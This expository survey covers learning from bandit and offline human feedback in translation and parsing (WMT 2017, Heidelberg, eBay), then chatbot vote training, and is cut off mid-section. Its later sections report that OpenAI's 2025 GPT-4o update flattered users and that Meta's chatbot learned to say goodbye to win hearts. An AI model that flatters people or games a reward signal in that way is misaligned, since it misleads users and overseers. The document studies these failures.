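The held-out results are a fairer test, and on them the two kinds of training were about equal. Training on references did clearly better when the starting models had made only one supervised pass. It added 3.94 points in German and 2.31 in Chinese, compared with 1.61 and 0.92 for bandit learning. On the per-sentence measure, however, bandit learning improved these weak models by 7.07 and 3.60 points. Sampling may explain part of the difference between bandit learning's gains on the two measures, because a weak model spreads its probability over many words and often draws a poor one. If training only concentrates the probability on words the model already prefers, its samples improve a lot while its best translation hardly changes.

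The distortions did limited damage. Rounding had no effect on the per-sentence gain when at least six scores were possible, and even with yes/no scores the models improved by at least one point. Skew usually reduced the gain by less than 10%, although the harshest setting reduced it by 35% in Chinese. Variance did the most harm. About a fifth of the human variance caused no loss, but the full human level reduced the gain by about 30% in both languages, which would leave roughly 2 points in German and 0.8 in Chinese. Held-out BLEU followed a similar pattern.

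### The 2017 competition

The shared task at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, tested bandit learning on a larger scale and under stricter rules. Sokolov and colleagues, who organised it for Amazon and Heidelberg, put 1,297,974 German product sentences on a server. An entrant's system had to submit its English translation of one sentence before seeing the next, and it received one score per translation. Entrants could train their starting systems on news, parliamentary debates and web text, and practise on a separate server with 40,000 product sentences, but they never saw reference translations for the product sentences.

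The scores were again simulated. WMT (2017) had announced a combination of several quality measures, but the organisers ended up using smoothed sentence-level BLEU against one reference. Editors had rewritten many of the references to suit Amazon's customers, so a correct literal translation could score very badly. Wisniewski (2017), in *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, gives an example from the practice data. The system translated "einfach genial und absolut cool !" as "simply brilliant and totally cool !" and received 0.0086 out of 1, while a product code copied unchanged received 1. A German speaker would have been a much better judge of the first translation, so simulated feedback isn't always an easier version of human feedback.

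The organisers used three measures, because a good total could reflect either a good learner or a good starting system:

- **Cumulative reward** is the sum of all the scores, C = Σ Δ(tₖ), where Δ(tₖ) is the score of the k-th translation. A system loses points here whenever it tries out a poor translation in order to learn.
- **Regret** is the average shortfall from a system trained on the product references, R = (1/K) Σ (Δ(tₖ*) − Δ(tₖ)), where tₖ* is that system's translation and K is the number of sentences so far. If regret falls, the system is learning.
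- **Relative reward** is the change in BLEU on 4,000 fixed sentences, which the server inserted 12 times at regular intervals.

Most of the learners came from the organisers. They applied the expected-loss update to phrase-based and neural systems, and also tried a simpler method that shifts all the weights at random and uses the score to decide whether the shift was a good one. These are the systems that finished the whole sequence, with the average score per sentence in the last column:

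| System | Learned from the scores? | Cumulative reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, neural, with selected training data | No | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural, bandit learning | Yes | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Phrase-based starting system | No | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Phrase-based, bandit learning (Adam step sizes) | Yes | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural starting system | No | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Phrase-based, bandit learning (Adadelta step sizes) | Yes | 214,399 | 0.165 |
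| Neural, bandit learning with average-reward baseline | Yes | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Phrase-based, random shifts | Yes | 208,465 | 0.161 |
| Winner of the 2016 news translation task | No | 139,668 | 0.108 |
| Neural with whole-word vocabulary, bandit learning | Yes | 115,098 | 0.089 |
| Copying the German | No | 64,482 | 0.050 |

*The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* describes the winning entry, which made no use of the scores. The Maryland team collected German product sentences from the server and built one language model of product text and another of general text. They then selected the sentence pairs most like product text from an existing set of 4.5 million and trained a translator on them. Keeping the top 30% raised BLEU on the practice server from 18.70 to 20.16. The entry was a random mixture of six systems, some of them weaker, so the best one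 alone would probably have won by more.

The second-place neural system was the only learner that beat its starting system, and it did so by 7%. All three phrase-based learners finished below the phrase-based system they started from. Sokolov and colleagues conclude that learners of both types could outperform their static baselines, but the cumulative rewards support this only for the neural type. The average-reward baseline had added one to two BLEU points in the Heidelberg group's earlier simulations, but the neural learner that used it here finished 4% below its starting system.

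Cumulative reward is a hard test for a learner because exploration lowers it. Maryland's own bandit learner, a version of the actor-critic method, began about 3 BLEU points below the same model's normal output because it had to sample its translations. It needed to practise on about 40,000 sentences to catch up. A bug spoiled its run on the final server. The organisers limited the loss from exploration for their neural learners by sharply reducing both the randomness and the learning rate after sentence 700,000, so the systems practically stopped learning a little over halfway through.

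The learners did somewhat better on the other measures. Regret fell mostly in the first 100,000 sentences, and the best learners, including one of Maryland's, came close to the winning system. On the repeated test sentences, learners caught up with static systems in average sentence-level BLEU, but the static systems stayed ahead throughout in BLEU computed over the whole collection. The learners were improving on the score they received, but the improvement carried over only partly to the standard measure of translation quality.

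Wisniewski's entry for LIMSI, a French laboratory, used a weak learner that got little from these scores. It trained a linear model to predict a translation's score from 32 features, and used the predictions to choose translations. A bandit algorithm called UCB1 chose between this adapted system and the original one for each sentence. On the practice data, the original system alone scored 6,970 points, while the three adaptive versions scored between 6,060 and 6,596. The model's typical prediction error was about 0.24, larger than the average score of about 0.17.

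### Did the reward make the difference?

By 2018 many researchers were using reinforcement learning to improve translation, usually with reference translations available. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reported a state-of-the-art result for Chinese–English but called the training unstable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), however, reported that gains over strong modern systems were hard to get, and that one group's BLEU gains had not shown up when people judged the translations.

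Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, went further and suggested that the reward might contribute little to the gains. A trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words at each step, so sampling rarely produces any others. If all rewards are positive, each update makes the sampled word more likely, and the words that were already most probable gain probability even when a lower-ranked word is better. They called this sharpening of the distribution the peakiness effect. Earlier work on text generation had found that sharpening alone can improve output.

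The first test of the argument used a toy model that chooses one word from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words earned 1, and all others earned 0. Even with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, the correct word reached first place within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed after a million updates. In the real translation model, when the first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

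In their experiment with a full German–English system, training with a BLEU-based reward raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every sampled word a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72. The system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant to bring the average reward to zero. A system that was learning from the differences between rewards should still have learned after this change, and their toy model learned faster with it.

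If they were right, training on people's ratings could make a model's likely outputs even more likely, but could not teach it anything new. Kreutzer had developed several of the methods in question. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued that the earlier experiments had missed the case where reinforcement learning is most useful, which is adapting a model to a new kind of text.

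They ran the same tests in two settings. In one, the German–English model had already trained on references for the TED talks used in reinforcement learning. In the other, it had trained on the WMT 2015 collection and had to adapt to TED talks from scores alone. The rewards were simulated with BLEU, and these are the resulting test scores:

| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
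| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to include negative values | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations of the same sentence, so it needs more than bandit feedback. Ordinary training on the TED references gave 29.38 in the new domain.

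In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the model's distribution more than any other method. It raised the average probability of the model's most likely word by 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the plain BLEU reward. But it made the translations worse, and with a tenth of the learning rate it improved them by only 0.09 points. It also lowered the average probability of the words in the reference translations by 0.12, while the BLEU reward raised it by about 0.10. Sharpening alone therefore can't account for gains of two to four points.

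Sharpening the model's output distribution may still contribute to the gains. In the new domain, less random sampling gave a sharper distribution and a better score (23.82, against 22.62 with normal sampling), while more random sampling gave a flatter distribution and a worse score (21.58). But rescaling the rewards added almost a point without any extra sharpening, which is Kiegeland and Kreutzer's clearest evidence that sharpening doesn't explain all the gains. They also found that subtracting the average reward helped in both settings, whereas a similar step had stopped all learning for Choshen and colleagues. The two groups used different models, data and settings, and neither paper shows which of these caused the disagreement.

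The results agree that when a model has already trained on references for the same kind of text, reinforcement learning adds only about half a BLEU point. Such a small gain is weak evidence that the model has learned from the reward. The objection therefore applies in part to the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose models had already seen nearly all of the bandit sentences. Their gains shrank as the scores became noisier, so the scores contributed something. But the researchers didn't try a constant reward, and without that test it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from sharpening.

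The Heidelberg group's 2017 gains of 4.08 and 5.89 points are more convincing. Those models were adapting to new domains, and they improved by about as much as the 4.5 points that Kiegeland and Kreutzer reached with their best single-sample method. A translation system can therefore learn from one score per output if there is something new to learn and the score is informative. In all these experiments, however, the score came from a reference translation of the same sentence the system was translating.

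## Learning from the logs of a deployed system

In most of the experiments described so far, the systems learned online, changing their weights after each score. Companies with real users usually prefer offline learning, in which they log each input, output and piece of feedback, and later train a new system on the log. The Heidelberg group also called this counterfactual learning, because the aim is to work out how users would have responded to a system they never saw.

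### Why companies learn offline

If a system learns while people are using it, a run of misleading scores can make the next customer's translation worse. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, warn that some users give hostile or unrepresentative feedback. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. Honest feedback can also do damage if the learner attributes a low score to the wrong words. Engineers who train from a log instead can discard suspicious feedback and test the new system before customers use it. They can also reuse the log for many training runs.

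Companies are just as wary of exploration, so a commercial service normally shows every user its most probable translation rather than a sampled one, which is usually worse. Researchers call this deterministic logging.

### Why the usual correction fails

A log over-represents whatever the old system preferred to show. The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, needs the probability with which the old system chose each output. It multiplies each reward by the new system's probability for that output and divides by the old system's:

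V = (1/n) Σₜ rₜ × π(yₜ | xₜ) / μ(yₜ | xₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the t-th logged output, π is the new system's policy and μ is the old one's.

Suppose the old system showed translation A with probability 0.8 and translation B with probability 0.2, and users gave A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 0.9. A new system that showed A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 would get an average reward of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78. If the old system's log has 100 requests, 80 answered with A and 20 with B, the uncorrected average is 0.58. The correction multiplies each reward for A by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each reward for B by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, which gives (15 + 63)/100 = 0.78.

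Under deterministic logging, the old system always shows output A and never the alternative B, so the log contains no reward for B, and reweighting can't recover one. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, cite a 2008 proof that learning from a log is impossible unless the old system explored enough. Frequent changes to the deployed system can substitute for exploration, because successive versions show different outputs, but commercial translation systems change too rarely for that. The researchers tried to learn from deterministic logs anyway and compared several objectives.

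### Reward times probability

With μ equal to 1 for every logged output, the corrected average reduces to reward times probability:

V_plain = (1/n) Σₜ rₜ π(yₜ | xₜ)

This resembles the expected reward in online learning, which is an average over all the translations the system might produce. There, a poor translation can gain probability only if better ones lose it. The log holds only one translation of each sentence, so raising that translation's probability doesn't lower the probability of any other translation in the log.

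An example log contains one translation each of two different sentences, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the plain objective for several settings of the new system's probabilities, next to a reweighted objective that divides by the sum of those probabilities.

| Probability of the output rewarded 0.9 | Probability of the output rewarded 0.1 | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
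| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.90 |

The plain objective rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when both outputs become more likely, and it is higher when the bad translation has a probability of 0.8 than when it has a probability of 0.5. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved more generally, in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, that if every reward is above zero, the plain objective is highest when the new system gives every logged output a probability of 1. Such a system would have learned to copy the old one, including its mistakes.

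### Reweighting within the log

The reweighted objective is

V_reweighted = Σₜ rₜ π(yₜ | xₜ) / Σₜ π(yₜ | xₜ)

In the example, this objective equals 0.1 + 0.8s, where s is the good output's probability divided by the sum of both outputs' probabilities. It stays at 0.50 when both outputs become more likely by the same amount, and rises only when the good output becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Raising the probability of a poor translation now lowers the objective. Competition between outputs has the same effect in online learning.

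But the objective depends only on shares, so it also stays at 0.50 when both probabilities fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The system would then rarely produce either logged translation, and the objective does not account for what it produces instead, which could be worse than the translation that scored 0.1.

The last row of the table is even worse, because the reweighted objective is at its maximum of 0.90 although the system gives the good translation almost no probability. Lawrence and colleagues proved that this problem is also general. The maximum requires only that some output with the highest reward in the log keeps a probability above zero and that every output with a lower reward falls to zero. If the best reward in a log is 0.9, even a translation that earned 0.89 must fall to zero. Researchers can stop training earlier by checking the system's results on a separate set of sentences, but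 this doesn't control where the freed probability goes.

### Adding a reward model

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler's solution was to train a reward model on the log and use it to score translations that the old system never showed. Their "doubly controlled" objective is

V_DC = (1/n) Σₜ [ (rₜ − c r̂(xₜ, yₜ)) π̄(yₜ | xₜ) + c Σ_y r̂(xₜ, y) π(y | xₜ) ]

where r̂ is the reward model's prediction and π̄ is the probability of the logged output divided by the average of such probabilities over the log. The sum over y covers the candidate translations of the sentence, so the objective now falls if probability moves to candidates with low predicted rewards. The first term corrects the reward model on the outputs for which the log has a real reward.

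Suppose a logged translation received a reward of 0.1, and the reward model predicts 0.2 for it and 0.6 for an alternative. With c set to 1, the second term raises the probability of the alternative. The first term has a multiplier of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it slightly lowers the probability of the logged translation. c controls how much the objective relies on the reward model. The researchers either left it at 1 or set it to Cov(r, r̂)/Var(r̂), the value that makes the estimate least noisy.

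The reward model was a random forest that averaged the predictions of ten decision trees and used the same dozen or so features as the translation system. Its predictions for individual translations were off by about 15 BLEU points on TED talks and 11 on news, though its average prediction was within one point of the true average.

### What the simulated logs showed

The experiments adapted phrase-based systems to German–English TED talks, with 122,000 logged sentences, and to French–English news commentary, with 30,000. They again used sentence-level BLEU in place of users' feedback. The table gives the starting BLEU scores on the test sets and the gains from each kind of training.

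| Training | TED talks | News commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighted objective | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Doubly controlled, c = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| Doubly controlled, c fitted to the log | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The best version achieved 72% of the gain from references on TED talks and 40% on news. The reward model made a large difference on TED talks and a small one on news.

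The researchers then repeated the experiment with logs of sampled translations, for which the usual correction is valid. On TED talks, the corresponding gains were 0.58, 2.04 and 2.09 points, so a log with proper exploration was hardly better than one without. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that variety in the inputs provides some exploration. A system that always outputs its best guess may still translate the German word "Bank" as "bank" in one sentence and "bench" in another, and the rewards for the two translations give the learner some evidence about where each word fits. Other researchers had noticed a similar effect in online advertising. The explanation is plausible, but this kind of exploration cannot cover a word that the old system never chooses.

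Offline testing proved harder than offline learning. The researchers imagined a company that diverts a little of its traffic to sampled translations, and used 10,000 such translations to estimate the BLEU score of the system tuned on references. On TED talks, the estimates were 4 to 8 points too high. On news, one estimate was 7.8 points too low, another was 6.6 too high, and the best was about 1 too high. The systems a company would want to compare differed by one to three points, so most of these estimates were too inaccurate to show which to deploy.

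### Yes or no to each part of a map query

The first real users in this line of work judged database queries instead of translations. A semantic parser turns a question in ordinary language into a query that a computer can run. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) describes a parser that answers questions about OpenStreetMap, a world map maintained by volunteers. Few people can write correct queries for it, and checking the answers is no easier. For example, the map lists 951 hotels in Paris, so a user who asks how many there are cannot tell whether the answer is right.

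Lawrence and Riezler therefore asked people about the query. A program broke each query down into statements of eight possible types, such as the town, the kind of place and the type of question, and users marked each statement "Yes" or "No". For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the form listed Heidelberg as the town, "place : town" as the kind of place, "How many" as the question type and "South" as the direction. A user could reject the direction and accept the rest. Users could hover over a map label to read its description.

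The program then traced each answer back to the words of the query that had produced the statement. Words that produced accepted statements received a reward of 1, and words that produced rejected statements received a reward of 0. This largely solves the problem of finding the faulty words in a long output. It also simplifies training, because the word-level objective adds up rⱼ log p(yⱼ | y<ⱼ, x) over the words of the query, which amounts to ordinary supervised training on the parts of the parser's own output that a person has approved.

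The parser had first trained on 2,000 questions with correct queries. Nine people then judged the queries it produced for 1,000 new questions, except for five invalid queries. Each query got one judgement, as it would in real use. Filling in the form for a query took 16.4 seconds on average, so the log took about four and a half hours to collect. The users fully approved 531 queries.

Reweighting had to be adapted for neural networks because recomputing the probabilities of the whole log after each small batch would take far too long. Lawrence and Riezler computed the denominator from an earlier version of the model and refreshed it four times per pass through the data. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal justification. Between refreshes the denominator is constant, so it changes the size of the updates but no longer directly lowers the probability of poor outputs.

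They also tested the methods on a log of 22,765 questions, with feedback simulated by comparing the parser's output with the correct query. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of all questions that the parser answered correctly with the share of its non-empty answers that were correct.

| Training | 995 human judgements | 22,765 simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
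| Fully correct queries used as references | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain objective, one reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reweighted, one reward per query | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Plain, one reward per word | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Reweighted, one reward per word | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained one point from human feedback, which is small but statistically significant. It also beat the alternative of keeping only the fully approved queries and treating them as correct answers, which discards the correct parts of partly wrong queries. The simulated log produced a gain of seven points, but that log was 23 times as large and had no human error, so the comparison doesn't show how much additional human feedback would have helped.

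Most of the corrections concerned map labels. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the original parser searched for "landuse : retail", and the improved one for "shop : florist". Users had only accepted or rejected labels that the parser proposed, so it had presumably used "shop : florist" correctly for other questions, the kind of accidental exploration that Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler had described.

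### Star ratings from eBay's customers

The 2018 eBay study used feedback that customers had given while shopping. eBay translated the titles of English product listings into Spanish. When a customer moved the mouse over a translated title, the original appeared with a prompt to rate the translation on a five-star scale. Kreutzer and colleagues obtained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles and averaged the ratings for each title. A total of 40,064 titles averaged five stars.

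To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again. Their average ratings had practically no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). Another three annotators reviewed 2,000 customer ratings, and a majority of the three agreed with 42.3% of them, mostly the high ones.

The customers had no instructions, and a low rating might have expressed annoyance with the product, the picture or the purchase. But the experts were also an unreliable standard, because they hardly agreed with each other (kappa was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one of the study's own examples, the title for a packet of bean seeds listed three varieties, "yellow Berggold, purple King and green Top Crop". Customers gave the Spanish translation one star, while experts gave it an average of 4.66. The translation had moved "King" to the end,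 so that it was no longer part of the purple variety's name, and had left "Bean Bush" in English. The customers' rating might well have been the fairer one. The lack of correlation between customer and expert ratings shows that the two groups judged differently, but it only suggests that the customers judged badly.

The training results are stronger evidence against the ratings. The researchers started with a neural model whose training data had included no product titles and trained it in several ways. For the offline objectives, they reweighted within each batch of 30 and subtracted the average reward.

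| Training | BLEU | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Reweighted objective, customers' ratings | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Reweighted objective, shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled, customers' ratings | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Five-star translations used as references | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Random logged translations, same number | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| All logged translations used as references | 34.47 | 47.97 |

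Shuffling destroyed any information in the ratings by assigning each one to a random translation. The model did just as well with the shuffled ratings as with the real ones.

The doubly controlled version used a neural reward model trained on the star ratings. Its predictions correlated only weakly (0.12) with the ratings of unseen titles. Training against it raised the predicted rating by about 1.5 points, from 53.93 on a 100-point scale, while BLEU stayed the same and TER got much worse. The reward model gave high scores to translations with serious errors, and the translation model learned to produce more of them. The system already had a neural text generator and a reward model of human ratings as its main parts, and this kind of failure later became familiar.

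To test whether the offline methods were at fault instead of the ratings, the researchers repeated the training on 62,162 titles with simulated feedback. BLEU rose from 28.38 to 30.19 with the reweighted objective and to 31.11 with the reward model, while shuffled scores again brought no improvement (28.20). This reward model's predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.88. In a later study that collected ratings under controlled conditions, Kreutzer and colleagues took the contrast with the earlier result as evidence that unreliable ratings had caused the failure. But the offline methods also had limits. On French–English news, still with simulated scores, the reweighted objective barely changed the neural model's score (from 27.55 to 27.54), and the reward model added only 0.65 points.

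The large gains in the lower half of the table came from the logged translations themselves, not from their ratings. The researchers treated these translations as references, combining ordinary training with minimum risk training, in which the reward was BLEU overlap with the logged translation. Keeping only the five-star translations helped no more than choosing the same number at random, and using all the logged translations, regardless of rating, worked best. The starting model was learning to imitate eBay's production system, which had been trained on much more product-title data. Without these controls, someone who trained only on five-star translations could easily have attributed a gain of six BLEU points to the customers' ratings.

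### A reward from search queries

The researchers had more success with feedback that customers didn't know they were giving. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, eBay logged it with the query. After removing queries that had probably been mistranslated, the researchers had 164,065 examples.

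The query shows which Spanish word the customer uses for the product. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. eBay translated "candado" as "lock", but when it translated the title back into Spanish, it chose "cerradura", another word for a lock. The translated title therefore contained only one of the two query words, "bicicleta", and had a query recall of 0.5. The researchers gave each word of a translation a reward of 1 if that word, or one spelled much like it, appeared in the query, and 0 otherwise. They combined this reward with ordinary training on the logged translations because the model would otherwise have learned to write only query words.

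| Training | BLEU | TER | Query recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| All logged translations, no feedback | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Logged translations plus word-matching reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

BLEU rose by 6.14 points in total, but 6.01 of those points came from training on all the logged translations without any feedback. The reward itself improved BLEU by 0.13 points, TER by one point and query recall by about five points. The gain in recall is the clearest, but it was expected because recall is nearly the same as the reward. Still, the model's recall exceeded the logged translations' 65.33%, so the model was no longer just imitating the production system.

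Individual translations show both improvements and errors. The model learned to translate "drill" as "taladro" and make-up "brushes" as "brochas", the words that shoppers use. But in the same product title as "brushes", it translated "foundation", the cosmetic, as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. In another title, it took the word "para" ("for") from a query and dropped "women".

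This reward differs from bandit feedback in two ways. The researchers could use the query to score any translation of the title, including five new samples per title that no customer had seen. The useful information also came from the customer's own words, which served as a fragment of a reference translation. The clicks only selected titles for the log. Imitating the clicked titles gave 34.39 BLEU, compared with 34.47 for the star-rated ones, so the selection brought no visible benefit. The study is therefore good evidence that a company can learn from what its customers type, but weak evidence that it can learn from clicks or ratings.

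### Lessons for interactive systems

In their 2020 review of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues still described such logs as "gold mines", but listed precautions, including one about the scale of the rewards. If one to five stars are converted into numbers from 0 to 1, a two-star rating becomes 0.25, and training with the plain objective makes the two-star translation more likely. Subtracting the average reward corrects this, as it does in online learning.

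They also recommend training a reward model first and then using it to score as many new outputs as the learner needs, though they note that nobody had yet measured how much bias this introduces. They argue that researchers should study the design of the feedback form because it influences the reward. For example, in the two Heidelberg studies of 2018, fewer than a thousand forms with specific yes/no questions improved a parser, while 148,000 star ratings collected without instructions did not improve a translation system. They suggest that services can avoid interrupting users with forms by recording signals such as whether a user copies a translation unchanged or corrects it first.

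### Users' votes on language models

Large chatbot services now collect far more of the same kind of log. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

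According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made several changes, including adding the votes as an extra reward signal, that together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company wrote that votes "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, so it is uncertain how much the votes contributed.

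The case also shows a weakness in pre-release testing, one of the main attractions of offline learning. OpenAI's offline tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users responded well. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model that had learned to win votes would tend to do well in them.

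*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment from Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts from a million logged examples, 100,000 of them with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million messages from users.

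| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Unlike eBay's stars, the hearts clearly carried information that a model could learn from. But the 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and some of them came from the model saying goodbye. In one conversation, it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. When people typed gibberish, it repeatedly said "bye".

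Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, and messages in the log with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The log contains only one reply per message, so it cannot show whether the same user would have given a heart to a reply without the goodbye. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and training the chatbot on this reward led it to produce goodbyes. Lowering the weight on hearts limited this behaviour but did not remove the correlation that caused it.

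A second team at Meta, which builds characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gave users' reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only the predictions of thumbs-up votes and continued conversation, and only to select examples for supervised training. The reward for reinforcement learning came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. The team says that how to use users' reactions effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

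The users' conversations were still useful as a source of prompts if they were recent. In a live comparison of two models with the same starting point, the one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version scored 10.6% higher on the team's measure of engagement among active users than the one trained on prompts from conversations with older versions. A log gradually becomes less useful as the model being trained on it grows less like the model that produced it.

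## Human translation ratings and the reward models trained on them

After 148,000 star ratings from eBay's customers failed to improve a translation system, the Heidelberg group suspected that the ratings were too unreliable to learn from. Their second study of 2018 was the closest translation research came to RLHF before September 2019. Kreutzer and colleagues collected judgments under controlled conditions, measured their reliability, and trained reward models to predict them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a translation system to produce translations with high predicted scores.

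### The rating study

The researchers translated German TED talks into English with two neural systems, one trained on general text and the other a copy trained further on reference translations of TED talks. They selected 400 sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed widely in quality, according to an automatic measure of overlap with the reference.

Sixteen university students rated the translations one at a time, from 1 ("Very Bad") to 5 ("Very Good"). Fourteen students compared the pairs and chose the better translation or "no preference". All were fluent in German and English. They saw the German original but, like real users, no reference translation. The instructions were two sentences long and didn't explain what makes a translation good or bad. The researchers showed 200 of the single translations and 100 of the pairs a second time to check whether the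 students agreed with their own earlier judgments.

### How far the students agreed

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For star ratings, D_observed is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation, and D_expected is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. For example, if these were 1.54 and 2, alpha would be 1 − 1.54/2 = 0.23. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The researchers also computed alpha between each student's first and second judgments of the repeated items.

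| Feedback | Agreement between students | Average agreement of students with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Star ratings, standardised for each student | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons of pairs | 0.239 | 0.509 |

The students agreed only weakly with each other, and having them compare pairs instead of giving star ratings made almost no difference. Standardising the star ratings helped more, and the gain in agreement was statistically significant. Some students tended to give higher ratings than others, so the researchers subtracted each student's average rating and divided by that student's standard deviation. A 4 from someone who usually gives 2 then counts for more than a 4 from someone who usually gives 4. Comparisons have no scale to correct, but people can still differ, for example, in how readily they choose "no preference".

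Students were more consistent when they repeated their own comparisons than when they repeated their ratings, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Consistency varied a lot between students, so 30 students could easily have been too few to detect a real advantage. The students found comparing slightly easier, giving it an average of 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating.

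Examples from the study show what made some translations hard to judge. Everyone preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but opinion was split between plans that "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" and plans that "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds". Both are bad English, and the comparison form gave raters no way to record that. Among the translations rated singly, "Find out how you would survive" divided the students sharply. It is a good sentence, but the system left out the second sentence of the German original, and the students had to decide for themselves how heavily to penalize the omission.

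Agreement rose when the researchers dropped the students who contradicted themselves most. The eight most consistent star raters had an alpha of 0.506 with each other, while the five most consistent students in the comparison task reached only 0.391. Dropping the most disputed items, while keeping at least 70% of all items, raised alpha to 0.324 for stars and 0.352 for comparisons. Disagreement about stars therefore came largely from particular raters, while disagreement about comparisons had more to do with the pairs being compared. A service that can identify its careful raters could remove much of the disagreement about stars.

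These values describe single judgments, but the reward models learned from averages over many students. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. If all 16 students rated a translation, the reliability of their average was about 16 × 0.282 / (1 + 15 × 0.282) = 0.86. eBay's titles had about two ratings each. The students' feedback was much better than the eBay feedback partly because each translation had more ratings, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of attentive raters. The data set is also larger than "800 translations" suggests, since the students may have given as many as 16,000 ratings. A service that gets one rating per translation would have much noisier data.

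### Training the reward models

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one neural reward model on the star ratings and another of the same design on the comparisons.

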